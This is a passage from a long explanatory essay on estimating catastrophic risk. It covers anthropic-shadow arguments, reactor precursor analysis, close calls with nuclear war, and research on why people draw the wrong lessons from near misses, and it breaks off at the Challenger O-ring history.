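Survivors on the dangerous planets see a misleadingly quiet history. About 39% of them find just one eruption in 11 periods, compared with 10% of survivors on the other planets, most of whom find none. So for people who already know they survived, finding one eruption favours the higher risk by a likelihood ratio of 3.9. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survival itself favours the lower risk by 281 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower risk by 72 to 1, the same ratio that one eruption in 11 periods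 would give if eruptions were harmless.

The two effects cancel exactly for any choice of numbers. After *k* eruptions, the chance that life has survived them all is *Q*ᵏ, whatever *P* is. So once Jack has counted the eruptions, he can't learn anything more about how often they happen from how deadly they are. Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect, where a doctor interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

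The more general model that Ćirković and colleagues set out later in their own paper gives the same answer. It has *N* occasions for a disaster, each with probability α, and each disaster is lethal with probability β. The chance that *k* disasters happen and observers survive is

(*N* choose *k*) × αᵏ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

The lethality β appears only in the last factor, separately from α. With the paper's uniform priors, the posterior mean of α is (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is Laplace's rule without correction.

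The same holds for hazards that kill everyone. If *Q* is zero, Jack can be sure without examining any rocks that there has never been an eruption. Thomas says that Jack should still be confident that *P* is close to zero, just as he would be confident that a coin had almost no chance of landing heads after it had landed tails 1,000 times in a row. An estimate of exactly zero is probably too low, but only for the ordinary reason that a small risk can produce a record with no eruptions.

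### The net, the dog and the Martian

The belief that survivors learn nothing from surviving is probably appealing largely because of cases like this one. Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns nothing about small fish, because her net could not have caught any. Jack's position looks the same, because he could not have found a fatal eruption in his past.

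Thomas changes one detail so that Sarah knows someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The wide holes are then good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Her net could not have caught a small fish in either version, so what she can learn must also depend on whether having such a net is evidence about the pond. For Jack, the corresponding fact is that people have survived for many generations, which would have been very improbable if fatal eruptions were common.

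Medical studies show the same difference. A researcher who recruits ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet learns little about the diet from finding that none has died of a heart attack. If the researcher had picked the ten at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be strong evidence for the diet.

Thomas still has to show that Jack is like the second researcher, and starts with an ordinary coin. Jacob flips a coin many times and uses the frequency of heads as his estimate of its bias. Suppose a dog is watching who has a known chance of barking each time she sees heads, and she stays quiet throughout. Jacob should ignore her silence, because it depends on the number of heads, which he has already counted.

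In the next case, eruptions on Earth take the place of heads, and fatal eruptions take the place of barks. The observer is now Jill, who lives on Mars and would be alive whatever happened on Earth. She could have discovered that the Earthlings had died out, but she finds them still alive. She should reason as Jacob did and estimate *P* from the observed frequency.

The last step is to extend the argument from Jill to Jack. They can share all the geological evidence, and both know that people have lived on Earth for all those generations. They differ only in that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". It is hard to see how that could bear on volcanoes, so if Jill should trust the frequency, Jack should too.

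Toby Crisford (2022) had already made a similar argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It describes a planet where a catastrophe kills nobody but may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky have probably had fewer catastrophes than average, but they should estimate the rate from their history and ignore the sky. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues more broadly that this kind of inference applies to anything subject to uncertain selection, not just observers.

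If this is right, the earlier estimates were too cautious. In the fixed-timetable model of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, a species with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 has about a 1 in 485 million chance of lasting the 200,000 years it needs to produce scientists. Their correction takes the arrival of scientists as given, so it leaves out this probability. Thomas includes it, which restores the original bounds. For vacuum decay, the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang would then count as time without an event. The average time between events would be at least about 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence, compared with the 2.5 billion that Tegmark and Bostrom got from Earth's formation date.

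### The premise about chance

The step from the dog to the Martian assumes that someone who knows the chance of an event, and nothing else relevant, should match their confidence to that chance. For example, if they know that a coin has a 30% chance of landing heads, they should be 30% confident of heads. This seems obvious for coins, but it might not hold for eruptions, because eruptions affect how many people ever exist.

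Suppose Jacob has forgotten who he is, and thinks the world contains 10 people if a coin landed heads and 100 if it landed tails. The probability of turning out to be Jacob is 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so when he remembers his name, the odds he gives to the small world, and therefore to heads, rise tenfold. If his confidence in heads matched the known chance before he remembered, it will be higher than that chance afterwards. His confidence can match the chance before or after he remembers, but in general not both.

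Thomas applies the premise to people who know who they are, and accepts whatever follows about the case of total amnesia. Otherwise, ordinary reasoning about a coin flip would depend on how the flip affects the size of the future population, which seems absurd. This is reasonable, though Thomas expects others to disagree.

Philosophers who do want a rule for the amnesiac usually choose either the self-sampling assumption or the self-indication assumption. Under the first, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. The second adds that a possible world is more probable the more observers it contains.

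Self-sampling and self-indication lead to sharply different conclusions about the future. Suppose there will be either a billion humans in total or a trillion, with even odds, and a woman learns that she is human number 45,639,104. Under self-sampling, the smaller total becomes 1,000 times more likely than the larger, because she is 1,000 times more likely to have that number among a billion people than among a trillion. This inference is called the doomsday argument. Under self-indication, the odds start at 1,000 to 1 for the larger total, because it includes 1,000 times as many people, and learning her number brings them back to even.

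The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions can give the same answer about the anthropic shadow. Jessica Taylor expected self-sampling to support the shadow in a universe with only one inhabited world, but found that it did not. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (Taylor 2023) describes a cold war that has either a 99% or a 10% chance of ending in human extinction, with even odds at the start. A billion people live before the cold war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. For someone who finds that the cold war is over, both assumptions give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk, which leaves a probability of 1.1% for the higher one. The answers match because every remaining possibility has the same total population, and they can differ when those populations differ.

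Others might reject both assumptions and hold that nobody can learn anything from being alive, since they could never have observed the alternative. Crisford tests this with a game of Russian roulette using two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Someone who learns nothing from surviving has no reason to keep the same gun for a second round. But a player who keeps it has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while a player who switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because switching means using the dangerous gun once. In the comments, Jonas Moss first argued that survivors have to treat their existence as given. After this example, Moss withdrew the objection, agreeing that it seemed incoherent to do so when learning about the guns but not when choosing between them. Moss remained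 uneasy about treating non-existence as something a person could have observed.

The shadow has its best chance if the universe contains a great many inhabited planets. The two million planets in the table had different risks, but suppose instead that the risk is the same everywhere and nobody knows which value it has. With enough planets, some people will be looking back on 11 periods and one eruption whether *P* is 1/2 or 1/11. Crisford shows that the conclusion then depends on the reference class. If one person lives on each inhabited planet in each period, the eruption example gives these odds:

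| Assumption | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| Self-indication | lower risk, 72 to 1 |
| Self-sampling among everyone who ever lives | lower risk, about 8 to 1 |
| Self-sampling among people in the 11th period only | higher risk, 3.9 to 1 |

The drop from 72 to 8 comes from the doomsday argument. Under the lower risk, more people live in later periods, so it is more surprising to find oneself as early as the 11th. The last row shows the full anthropic shadow, because comparing only people who have already reached the 11th period ignores how few planets get that far.

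Crisford thinks this narrow reference class is arbitrary, and it isn't clear how to define it outside a toy model. The people at "our" stage of history might be those living 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or those living 100,000 years after their ancestors began to speak. That seems a strong objection to basing a risk estimate on this class, but it doesn't prove that the class is wrong, and philosophers have no agreed way of choosing one.

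### Lucky planets and fragile ones

Alexey Turchin defends the shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), a draft that came out before Thomas's paper. He concedes that self-indication is a strong argument against extreme versions, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years, but thinks a weaker shadow could remain because really safe planets may be rare. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of surviving and another 10 are certain to survive, about 100 of the dangerous planets will survive, so survivors should bet 10 to 1 that their planet is a dangerous one.

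The arithmetic is right, but survival still counts as evidence in it, because it cuts the odds from 1,000 to 1 down to 10 to 1. The remaining pessimism comes entirely from assuming that dangerous planets were so common to begin with. Turchin has some independent support for that assumption from Tyrrell's computer simulations of the climates of Earth-like planets, in which chance played a significant part in whether a planet stayed habitable. The dispute is therefore about the prior, and better models of planets could help settle it.

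Turchin also rejects the reassurance Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew from the possibility of early observers. He counts as observers only people who can understand the anthropic shadow, and such people have existed for about 50 years. The result therefore again depends on the choice of reference class.

His more unusual claim is that survivors may live in exceptionally fragile conditions, which he calls anthropic fragility. He imagines a natural nuclear reactor in Earth's core with a 50% chance of exploding, and killing everything, in any 100 million years. Earth would have had about a 1 in 35 trillion chance of lasting 4.5 billion years, but its inhabitants would still have an even chance of surviving another 100 million. The danger is that doing something new could trigger the catastrophe, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon that might otherwise have held for a long time.

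This can happen only if some quantity is building up towards a threshold, human activity pushes it further in a way that nature never did, and people don't know where the threshold is. Turchin's main worry is runaway global warming. About 55 million years ago the planet warmed by around 8°C and then recovered. He does not find this comforting, because if such episodes usually ended all life, anyone looking back would see only the exceptions.

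Part of this argument holds even without an anthropic shadow. Suppose a balloon is equally likely to burst at any pressure between 0 and 100 units, and it is intact at 90. The chance that it bursts within the next unit is now 1 in 10, up from 1 in 100 for the first unit, and this would be true even if the burst were harmless. But surviving to 90 only rules out thresholds below 90. It does not make a threshold of 91 any more likely relative to one of 99, so people can't infer from being alive that they are close to the threshold. The ancient warming is also still useful evidence. If it had a 99% chance of running away, the climate's recovery was a 1 in 100 event, which is evidence against a risk that high.

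The stronger reason for concern is that human disturbances differ from the natural ones in the record. Turchin points out that carbon dioxide is now rising much faster than it did in earlier warm periods. A record of surviving slow changes may be weak evidence that we would survive a fast one, just as Ariane 4's successful flights were weak evidence that its software would work on Ariane 5.

Even someone who believes in the anthropic shadow has little reason to discount the 80 years without nuclear war. Turchin himself thinks that a nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone, so the selection effect should not be strong, although he suspects that people underestimate how easily an accident could start one. Taylor relays Michael Vassar's related point that if nuclear wars were frequent and usually left survivors who rebuilt, most people would live after one, and we should expect to find traces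 of past nuclear wars.

The risk of a fatal event can still be higher than its absence from the record suggests. If Jack finds eruptions in 1 period out of 11 and knows that 90% of eruptions are fatal, he should put the risk of a fatal eruption in the next period at about 8%, even though his history contains none. He can infer this from the eruptions that people survived. If he does not know how deadly eruptions are, surviving them is also evidence that they are milder than he feared. With the uniform priors of Ćirković and colleagues, his estimate of their lethality is 1/(*k* + 2) after *k* survived eruptions, so it falls from 1/2 with none to 1/3 after one. Over 11 periods, a single survived eruption would therefore raise his estimate of the risk of a fatal eruption in the next period only from 3.8% to 5.1%.

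## How much should a near miss change the estimate?

Jack could estimate the risk of a fatal eruption from the eruptions that people had survived. Engineers do something similar with near misses, which are events that had a real chance of ending in disaster but did not. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, when one ran over debris on a runway. A tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, points out that the first half of this sequence had already happened many times in the Concorde fleet. Concorde tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Data from other aircraft could have given rough figures for how often leaking fuel catches fire and how often a fire causes a crash.

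This method is called precursor analysis. A precursor is an event that forms the first part of a known path to disaster, and a barrier is a safeguard, human or technical, that can stop it from going further. For each path,

yearly risk = precursors per year × chance that the barriers fail

and the analyst adds up the paths. If a path has several barriers, the second factor is a product, in which each term is the chance that a barrier fails given that the earlier ones have failed. Precursors are much more common than disasters, so their rate is fairly easy to measure. Most of the difficulty is in the chance that the barriers fail.

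### How reactor regulators grade an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has the best-developed programme of this kind. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates it to the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island damaged a reactor core in Pennsylvania. The programme was meant to judge the risk from all American plants as a group.

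The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. Plants typically submit 100 to 200 event reports a year, and a contractor uses written criteria to discard about 85% of them. For the rest, an analyst can use a computer model of the plant, which contains the combinations of failures that would damage the core and a probability for each failure. The analyst marks whatever failed in the event as failed, leaves everything else with a chance of failing, and recalculates. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that an event like this one would damage the core. If equipment was out of order but no emergency occurred that required it, the analyst calculates how much the risk of core damage rose during that time.

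Equipment that worked on the day therefore still counts as something that could have failed, which keeps the happy ending out of the grade.

The NRC generally classes an event as a precursor if the probability that it would lead to core damage is at least 1 in a million, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page. A precursor is "important" if that probability is at least 1 in 10,000 and "significant" if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The most recent significant precursor was at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, where the problems included cracked nozzles and a degraded lid on the reactor vessel. The NRC estimated the probability of core damage there at 6 in 1,000.

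On August 10, 2020, a storm with winds that probably peaked near 130 miles an hour damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down, two diesel generators took over, and operators restored outside power about 25 hours later. Debris clogged a strainer in the water supply that cooled one generator, but operators bypassed it and both generators kept running. The NRC analyst Christopher Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, graded the event at 8 in 10,000. About 35% of that grade came from one imagined sequence, in which both generators and two high-pressure cooling systems fail and nobody restores power within 30 minutes.

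The grade would have been about ten times higher without the portable pumps and generators that the plant kept for emergencies. Data on the reliability of this equipment was scarce. A review of early figures suggested that portable generators fail to start 3 to 10 times as often as fixed ones. Hunter assumed that portable equipment in general was three times as likely to fail, so even a reactor grade includes some judgment.

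In 2024, plants submitted 165 event reports, of which the NRC analysed 24, and it identified ten precursors in all. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Counting precursors alone would miss most of the difference in risk between them. Two of the 74, including Duane Arnold, were important, and those two account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each carried about 67 times as much risk as one of the others.

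The absence of accidents barely tests these grades. Neither of the two important events reached 1 in 1,000, so the grades for the whole decade add up to roughly 0.001 to 0.003 expected accidents. Even if every grade had been ten times too low, the chance of a decade without an accident would still have been about 97% or better. The grades are believable mainly because pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures.

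### Twenty near misses, all stopped

A near miss is evidence that danger arises, and also that the barriers can stop it. Suppose a hazard has produced 20 near misses in 60 years and none of them became a disaster. They arrive at a rate of 20/60 a year, or one every three years. With a flat prior on the chance that the barriers fail, Laplace's rule puts that chance at 1/22 after 20 successes. The yearly risk is then

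(20/60) × (1/22) ≈ 1.5%

Someone who had never heard of the near misses, and applied Laplace's rule to 60 clean years, would get 1/62, or 1.6%. So learning about 20 alarming events has lowered the estimate very slightly. If historians then found another 180 near misses in the same period, all stopped, it would rise only to 1.65%. For *k* near misses in *n* years, the estimate is

*k* ÷ (*n*(*k* + 2))

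which approaches 1/*n* as *k* grows. Each extra near miss raises the rate of danger, but it also raises confidence in the barriers by almost the same proportion.

Grading the near misses can change the answer much more. If an analyst can say how likely each one was to end in disaster, the yearly risk is the sum of those probabilities divided by the number of years:

| Chance that each near miss would end in disaster | Expected disasters in 60 years | Yearly risk | Chance of stopping all 20 |
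|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.003% | 99.8% |
| All 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03% | 98% |
| 19 at 1 in 1,000, one at 1 in 3 | 0.35 | 0.6% | 65% |
| All 1 in 20 | 1 | 1.7% | 36% |

The count is the same in every row, but the yearly risk varies by a factor of 500. In the third row, a single event accounts for 95% of the risk.

The last column shows that the clean outcome isn't enough to choose between the rows. Like a run of clean years, it rules out only high risks, and stopping all 20 is only 2.8 times more probable in the first row than in the last. The analyst also has to know something about the barriers beyond the fact that they held.

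### Close calls with nuclear war

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to cover every way in which a nuclear war could start. They found 14 scenarios on two main branches. On one branch, a government in a war or crisis decides to strike first. On the other, it wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack, and launches what it thinks is retaliation. The yearly rate is the sum of the two:

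(threats per year × chance that one leads to a first strike) + (false beliefs per year × chance that one leads to a launch)

To begin filling in the numbers, they compiled 60 historical incidents, from the Cuban missile crisis to the loading of a training tape into a live American warning computer in 1979. They did not calculate a total because they would have had to judge how close each incident came to war, and they thought the result would involve considerable guesswork and would probably be quite mistaken. Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many incidents came quite close to war, while Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since the Second World War had.

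An incident from October 1962 shows how hard it is to grade a near miss. American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped him. Hellman suggests a probability of around 25% that the submarine would have used it, because one of the two officers wanted to. Baum and colleagues also cite an account in which Arkhipov helped to calm the captain down but the submarine never came close to firing. If that account is right, the grade should be much lower than 25%.

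Hellman still thinks rough grading is possible. He treats each of the 66 years after 1955 as a coin toss, with heads for nuclear war. Every toss has come up tails, but how the coin landed also matters. It is probably weighted heavily towards tails if it fell flat every time, but the weighting may be much weaker if it sometimes teetered on its edge. He argues that it teetered in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. He thinks the worst month of that crisis, which was 0.13% of the whole period, probably contained more than 10% of the period's risk.

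He estimates the risk to be on the order of 1% a year, meaning between about a third of a percent and 3%. He thinks 10% is too high because the world has survived for 66 years, and 0.1% is too low because it would mean that present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. At the past rate of one major crisis in 66 years, that period would include about 15 major crises, and he expects that at least one of them would end in war.

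That last step already assumes a probability that the Cuban crisis would have ended in war. If a major crisis occurs once every 66 years, a risk of 0.1% a year means that each has about a 1 in 15 chance of ending in war. With the same historical record, Kennedy's odds of one in three to one in two would make the risk from such crises 0.5% to 0.8% a year, while Bundy's 1 in 100 would make it 0.015%, well below what Hellman considers plausible.

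An earlier model by Hellman, from 2008, has the same weakness. As Baum and colleagues describe it, Hellman estimated from history that events capable of starting a Cuban-style crisis occur at a rate of 0.06 a year and that a third of them start one. He had no historical data on the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, or that this use leads to full-scale war, so he let each probability range from 10% to 50%. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance of full-scale war per year, and the whole 25-fold range comes from the two steps without data. Hellman has since said that he no longer follows his earlier practice of using conservative figures to avoid appearing alarmist.

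Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, uses only two incidents, the Cuban crisis and a false alarm in the Soviet Union in 1983. They were 21 years apart, and another 36 years had passed without a third. If such incidents arrive at random with an average gap of τ years, the likelihood of this record is

*e*^(−(21 + 36)/τ) ÷ τ

which is highest when τ is 57. For the chance that an incident leads to war, Graves uses a distribution with an average of 44%, most of it between 30% and 60%. That gives 0.44/57, or about 0.8% a year, and about 27% over 40 years. (His abstract gives 11% over 40 years, which does not follow from these inputs.)

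The estimate depends on the starting year. Counting from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 gives two incidents in 70 years instead of one in 57, which raises the risk to about 1.3% a year. The 44% chance that an incident leads to war affects the estimate even more. The peaceful end of both incidents is little evidence against that figure, because the distribution behind it gives about a 32% chance of that outcome.

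In *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, Turchin estimates risk from how often near misses happen, without grading individual events. Several industries report 50 to 100 near misses for every accident, and other surveys give ratios of 300, 600 or even 3,000 to one. Turchin assumes a ratio of 100 to 1 and about one near miss a year worldwide, counting epidemics as well as nuclear alerts, and concludes that a global catastrophe could happen within 50 to 100 years. One commenter varied these inputs to estimate the chance of a nuclear winter per century. It was 63% with one near miss in each year of cold war and a ratio of 100 to 1, and 0.21% with a tenth as many near misses and a ratio of 3,000 to 1.

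The ratio also depends on what people count as a near miss. The NRC's figures imply tens of thousands of precursors for each core-damage accident, because an event can qualify with only a 1 in a million chance of leading to core damage. The 100 to 1 ratio comes from factory incidents, so there is little basis for applying it to nuclear alerts without a reason to think the two are similar.

Several of these estimates are close to 1% a year, but they do not confirm one another. About one severe crisis in 60 years, with a middling chance of ending in war, gives a figure just under 1%. Laplace's rule gives a similar figure without counting any crises. The agreement comes mostly from a shared assumption that the chance of failure is neither very small nor very large.

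### Luck or good control?

The same incidents can be read as reassuring. Luisa Rodriguez, in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), noticed that several of the accidental close calls ended in much the same way, with people looking for a second source of evidence, finding none, and standing down. In 1960, American warning systems reported a Soviet missile launch with 99.9% certainty, but officers worked out that the radar had detected the rising moon. In 1980, a faulty computer chip sent bomber crews to prepare for take-off, until staff found that no other system had detected any missiles. This may mean that the system for catching mistakes works well, although Rodriguez calls it very weak evidence.

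The small number of known close calls supports that caution. Rodriguez counts 18 of this accidental kind in the list that Baum and colleagues compiled. Even if the checks failed 15% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance of 18 successes in a row. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 alarms without a failure to show that the checks fail less than once in 1,000. The people who run the warning systems probably know about many more false alarms than historians do, and that data could help. In a model by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, an American alarm has to pass through three conferences of increasing seniority before anyone decides to launch. Records of how many alarms got past the first and second could be used to measure the probabilities for those steps. There is no such record for the final decision, so the model's results vary widely. Its median estimate for accidental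 war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%.

Close calls also differ in which safeguards worked and how many failed. When a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, one of its nuclear bombs went through three of its four arming steps as it fell. A later official report concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. To judge how serious this near miss was, an engineer would need to know how often such a switch fails in a crash, and a historian would have to judge whether an accidental nuclear explosion on American soil would have led to war.

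The Brookings objection, that nothing can decide between Kennedy's estimate and Bundy's, applies to all of this grading. The commentary quotes the economist Alain Enthoven telling an Air Force general, "I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Neither man had seen a sample of crises from which to estimate a frequency.

But facts can still change a grade. In October 1962, most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes on Cuba followed by an invasion. They did not know that Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons, a fact that became public only in 1992. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary during the crisis, later said that Soviet forces would almost surely have used nuclear weapons against an invasion. Anyone who had thought an invasion safe because they assumed there were no such weapons should then have raised their estimate of the risk. The account in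 which the submarine was never close to firing is a reason to lower the estimate. Such evidence probably can't bring two people who start as far apart as Kennedy and Bundy into agreement, but it does make some estimates better informed than others.

Hellman also suggests estimating only how often major crises occur, and trying to make them rarer. This avoids the disputed step, and people can check the estimate because they usually survive major crises and can count them. However, this approach doesn't give a probability of war.

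### What distorts the count

Governments keep many near misses secret, and the people responsible have good reason to hide them. Turchin guesses that the public knows about only one in ten near misses involving nuclear weapons. Missing events barely change an estimate that only counts near misses, as the step from 20 to 200 showed, but they matter a great deal if they were the closest ones. There seem to have been fewer near misses since the Cold War, but the details of recent ones may still be classified. Efforts at restraint can also be hidden, as the Brookings work stresses, and overlooking them makes the risk look higher than it was.

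The choice of cases is another problem. American law requires reactor operators to report certain events, and the NRC applies the same written criteria to all the reports. But historians of nuclear close calls depend on what others have found and written about. Baum and colleagues say they probably identified a large share of the incidents involving conventional wars or the United States, but a small share of those related to nuclear terrorism. Their list includes the Falklands War of 1982, when Britain sent nuclear depth charges to the South Atlantic aboard its aircraft carriers and then decided to return them to England. That belongs in a broad survey, but it would make little sense to count it alongside the Cuban crisis as a second near miss.

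Barriers can also fail together. At Duane Arnold, the storm that cut the outside power also threw debris into the cooling water for the backup generators. Suppose each of the plant's two strainers clogs in one storm out of 100. If they clogged independently, both would clog in one storm out of 10,000. Hunter instead assumed that about one clogging event in eight would affect both, which means both would clog in about one storm out of 450. The analysis also treats some human errors as completely dependent, so a crew that fails to set up one emergency pump is assumed to fail with the other too.

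A political crisis can have the same effect on the barriers against nuclear war. Baum and colleagues point out that high tension makes some kinds of false alarm more frequent and leaders more likely to believe them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of years contain a severe crisis. In a calm year there is one false alarm, and the checks fail once in 10,000 alarms. In a crisis year there are five false alarms, and the checks fail once in 50. Crises would then produce only 9% of the false alarms but 95% of the risk. A list of 18 false alarms would contain one or two from a crisis, so even if the checks had caught all 18, we would learn almost nothing about the conditions in which war is most likely to start.

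Finally, analysts who grade a past event know how it ended, which encourages psychological errors and also affects which warnings they notice. After the Concorde crash, the burst tyres look like an obvious precursor. But Hellman also mentions cracks that Air France found in the wings of four aircraft the day before the crash, pieces of the elevons and rudders that had come off in flight, and 152 engine problems identified in 1998, 55 of which counted as significant risks. Someone analysing the fleet in 1999 would have had to grade several possible paths to a crash without knowing which one an aircraft would follow.

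## Why do people and organisations draw the wrong lesson from near misses?

When analysts at the NRC grade an event at a reactor, they deliberately disregard the fact that it ended well. Most people instead judge an event by how it ended. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study risk at Georgetown University's business school, have tested this in a series of experiments. They define "near miss" a little more narrowly than engineers do, as an event in which luck helped to prevent a disaster.

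### Praise for a lucky manager

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional project manager. In the scenario, which they later described in a *Harvard Business Review* article with Peter Madsen, the manager was supervising the launch of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, he or she skipped a peer review and did not look into a possible design flaw. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the scenario had three endings. In the first, the mission succeeded without a problem. In the second, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the sun happened to be in a position that let the spacecraft keep sending data. In the third, the sun was not in that position and the mission failed.

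Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the plain success, and significantly worse after the failure. Both the students and the people from the space industry did this. But the near miss and the failure involved the same flaw and differed only in the position of the sun, so anyone judging by what the mission had revealed would have rated the manager similarly in those two cases.

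Dillon and Tinsley then had participants run a simulated Mars rover and decide for themselves whether to drive it in conditions that might damage its wheels. In one experiment, the researchers showed everyone the same data on past failures but gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. People with the near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suspect that the feeling of risk comes from association and the estimate from following rules, so one can change without the other.

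### Is it a mistake to feel safer?

These people weren't obviously wrong, because it is partly good news when barriers hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rovers have driven through 100 dust storms and broken a wheel in 30 of them. Three more drives without a broken wheel lower the estimate from 30% to 30/103, or 29%. If the 30% was only an engineer's guess, worth about as much evidence as ten drives, the same three drives lower it to 3/13, or 23%. Neither change would justify a very different decision unless the choice was already close.

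Hurricane experiments also suggest that people who learn of a near miss do more than update their estimate of the probability of damage. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people who had information about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance, even if they had a special interest in risk and natural disasters. A second study, about whether to evacuate, varied the statistical probability of damage, and the near-miss information still had a strong effect. If people were using near misses only to estimate an unknown probability, telling them the probability should have removed most of that effect.

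Dillon concludes in *Close encounters* that a harmless near miss mainly changes how dangerous a hazard seems, rather than how likely people think it is, and that it does so through what they remember of it. Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* that people who heard about a near miss without visible harm became more optimistic in general, which helped to explain why they took fewer precautions. Their general appetite for risk did not change.

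Most of this research uses hypothetical storms, and real residents may behave differently. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two 1996 hurricanes. People in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later, their unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions. This is some evidence against a large effect outside the laboratory, although people who evacuated may differ from those who sit through a storm unharmed.

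### Disasters that almost happened

Describing the same kind of event differently can reverse the effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a house, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, among people with varying levels of expertise.

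Researchers call near misses "resilient" when they seem reassuring and "vulnerable" when they seem alarming. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, points out that these are mostly two ways of seeing the same event. For example, people can take the same false missile warning as evidence that officers check their instruments or that a computer chip nearly started a war.

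An alarming view of near misses leads people to take more precautions, which is what a hurricane agency wants, but it can be inaccurate. Someone who describes every false alarm as a war that almost happened will overestimate the risk. Neither an alarming nor a reassuring description can replace an assessment of how close the event came to disaster.

Alarm about a near miss also fades over time. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* combined a field study with two laboratory experiments on failed attacks. As time passed, people thought that similar attacks were less likely to be a danger and that the failed attack had been further from succeeding. If no more attacks follow, that might be a reason to lower the estimate of future risk, but it does not change how close the past attack came to succeeding.

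### Learning from too few cases

People have trouble learning about rare disasters even without near misses to mislead them. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave students choices such as a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Some students read the odds. Others had to estimate them by pressing two buttons on a screen as often as they liked and seeing the outcomes, before making one choice that counted. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from experience.

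The students who learned from experience typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times in all. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. The students also seemed to give more weight to their most recent results, which made their effective sample even smaller.

The same thing would happen to managers. Suppose 100 of them each supervise 20 missions, and every mission has a 1% chance of disaster. About 82 will never see a disaster, so their observed rate is zero. The other 18 will see a rate of at least 5%. The average over all 100 is correct, but most of the managers have experience that understates the risk. They could fix this by pooling their records, roughly as the NRC does for reactors.

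*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, 1991) describes how organisations learn when they have few cases. They can study a single event in detail and from several points of view. They can also study events that nearly happened, because the same conditions could have produced a different outcome. On this view, a near-collision between two aircraft can teach almost as much as a crash. But a near-collision can also be taken as evidence of safety, because the pilots avoided the crash, an ambiguity that the paper noted and later experiments exploited.

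They also warned that an organisation's members can come to share a stable but false interpretation of its history. If everyone agrees about what the near misses mean, their agreement may make the interpretation seem better supported than it is.

### Damage that became normal

Something like this happened before the loss of *Challenger*. Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between the segments of the shuttle's boosters. The design did not allow for any damage to them. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. Nothing else had gone wrong, so flights continued. Similar damage kept turning up, and each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers had another example of a damaged seal that had held.

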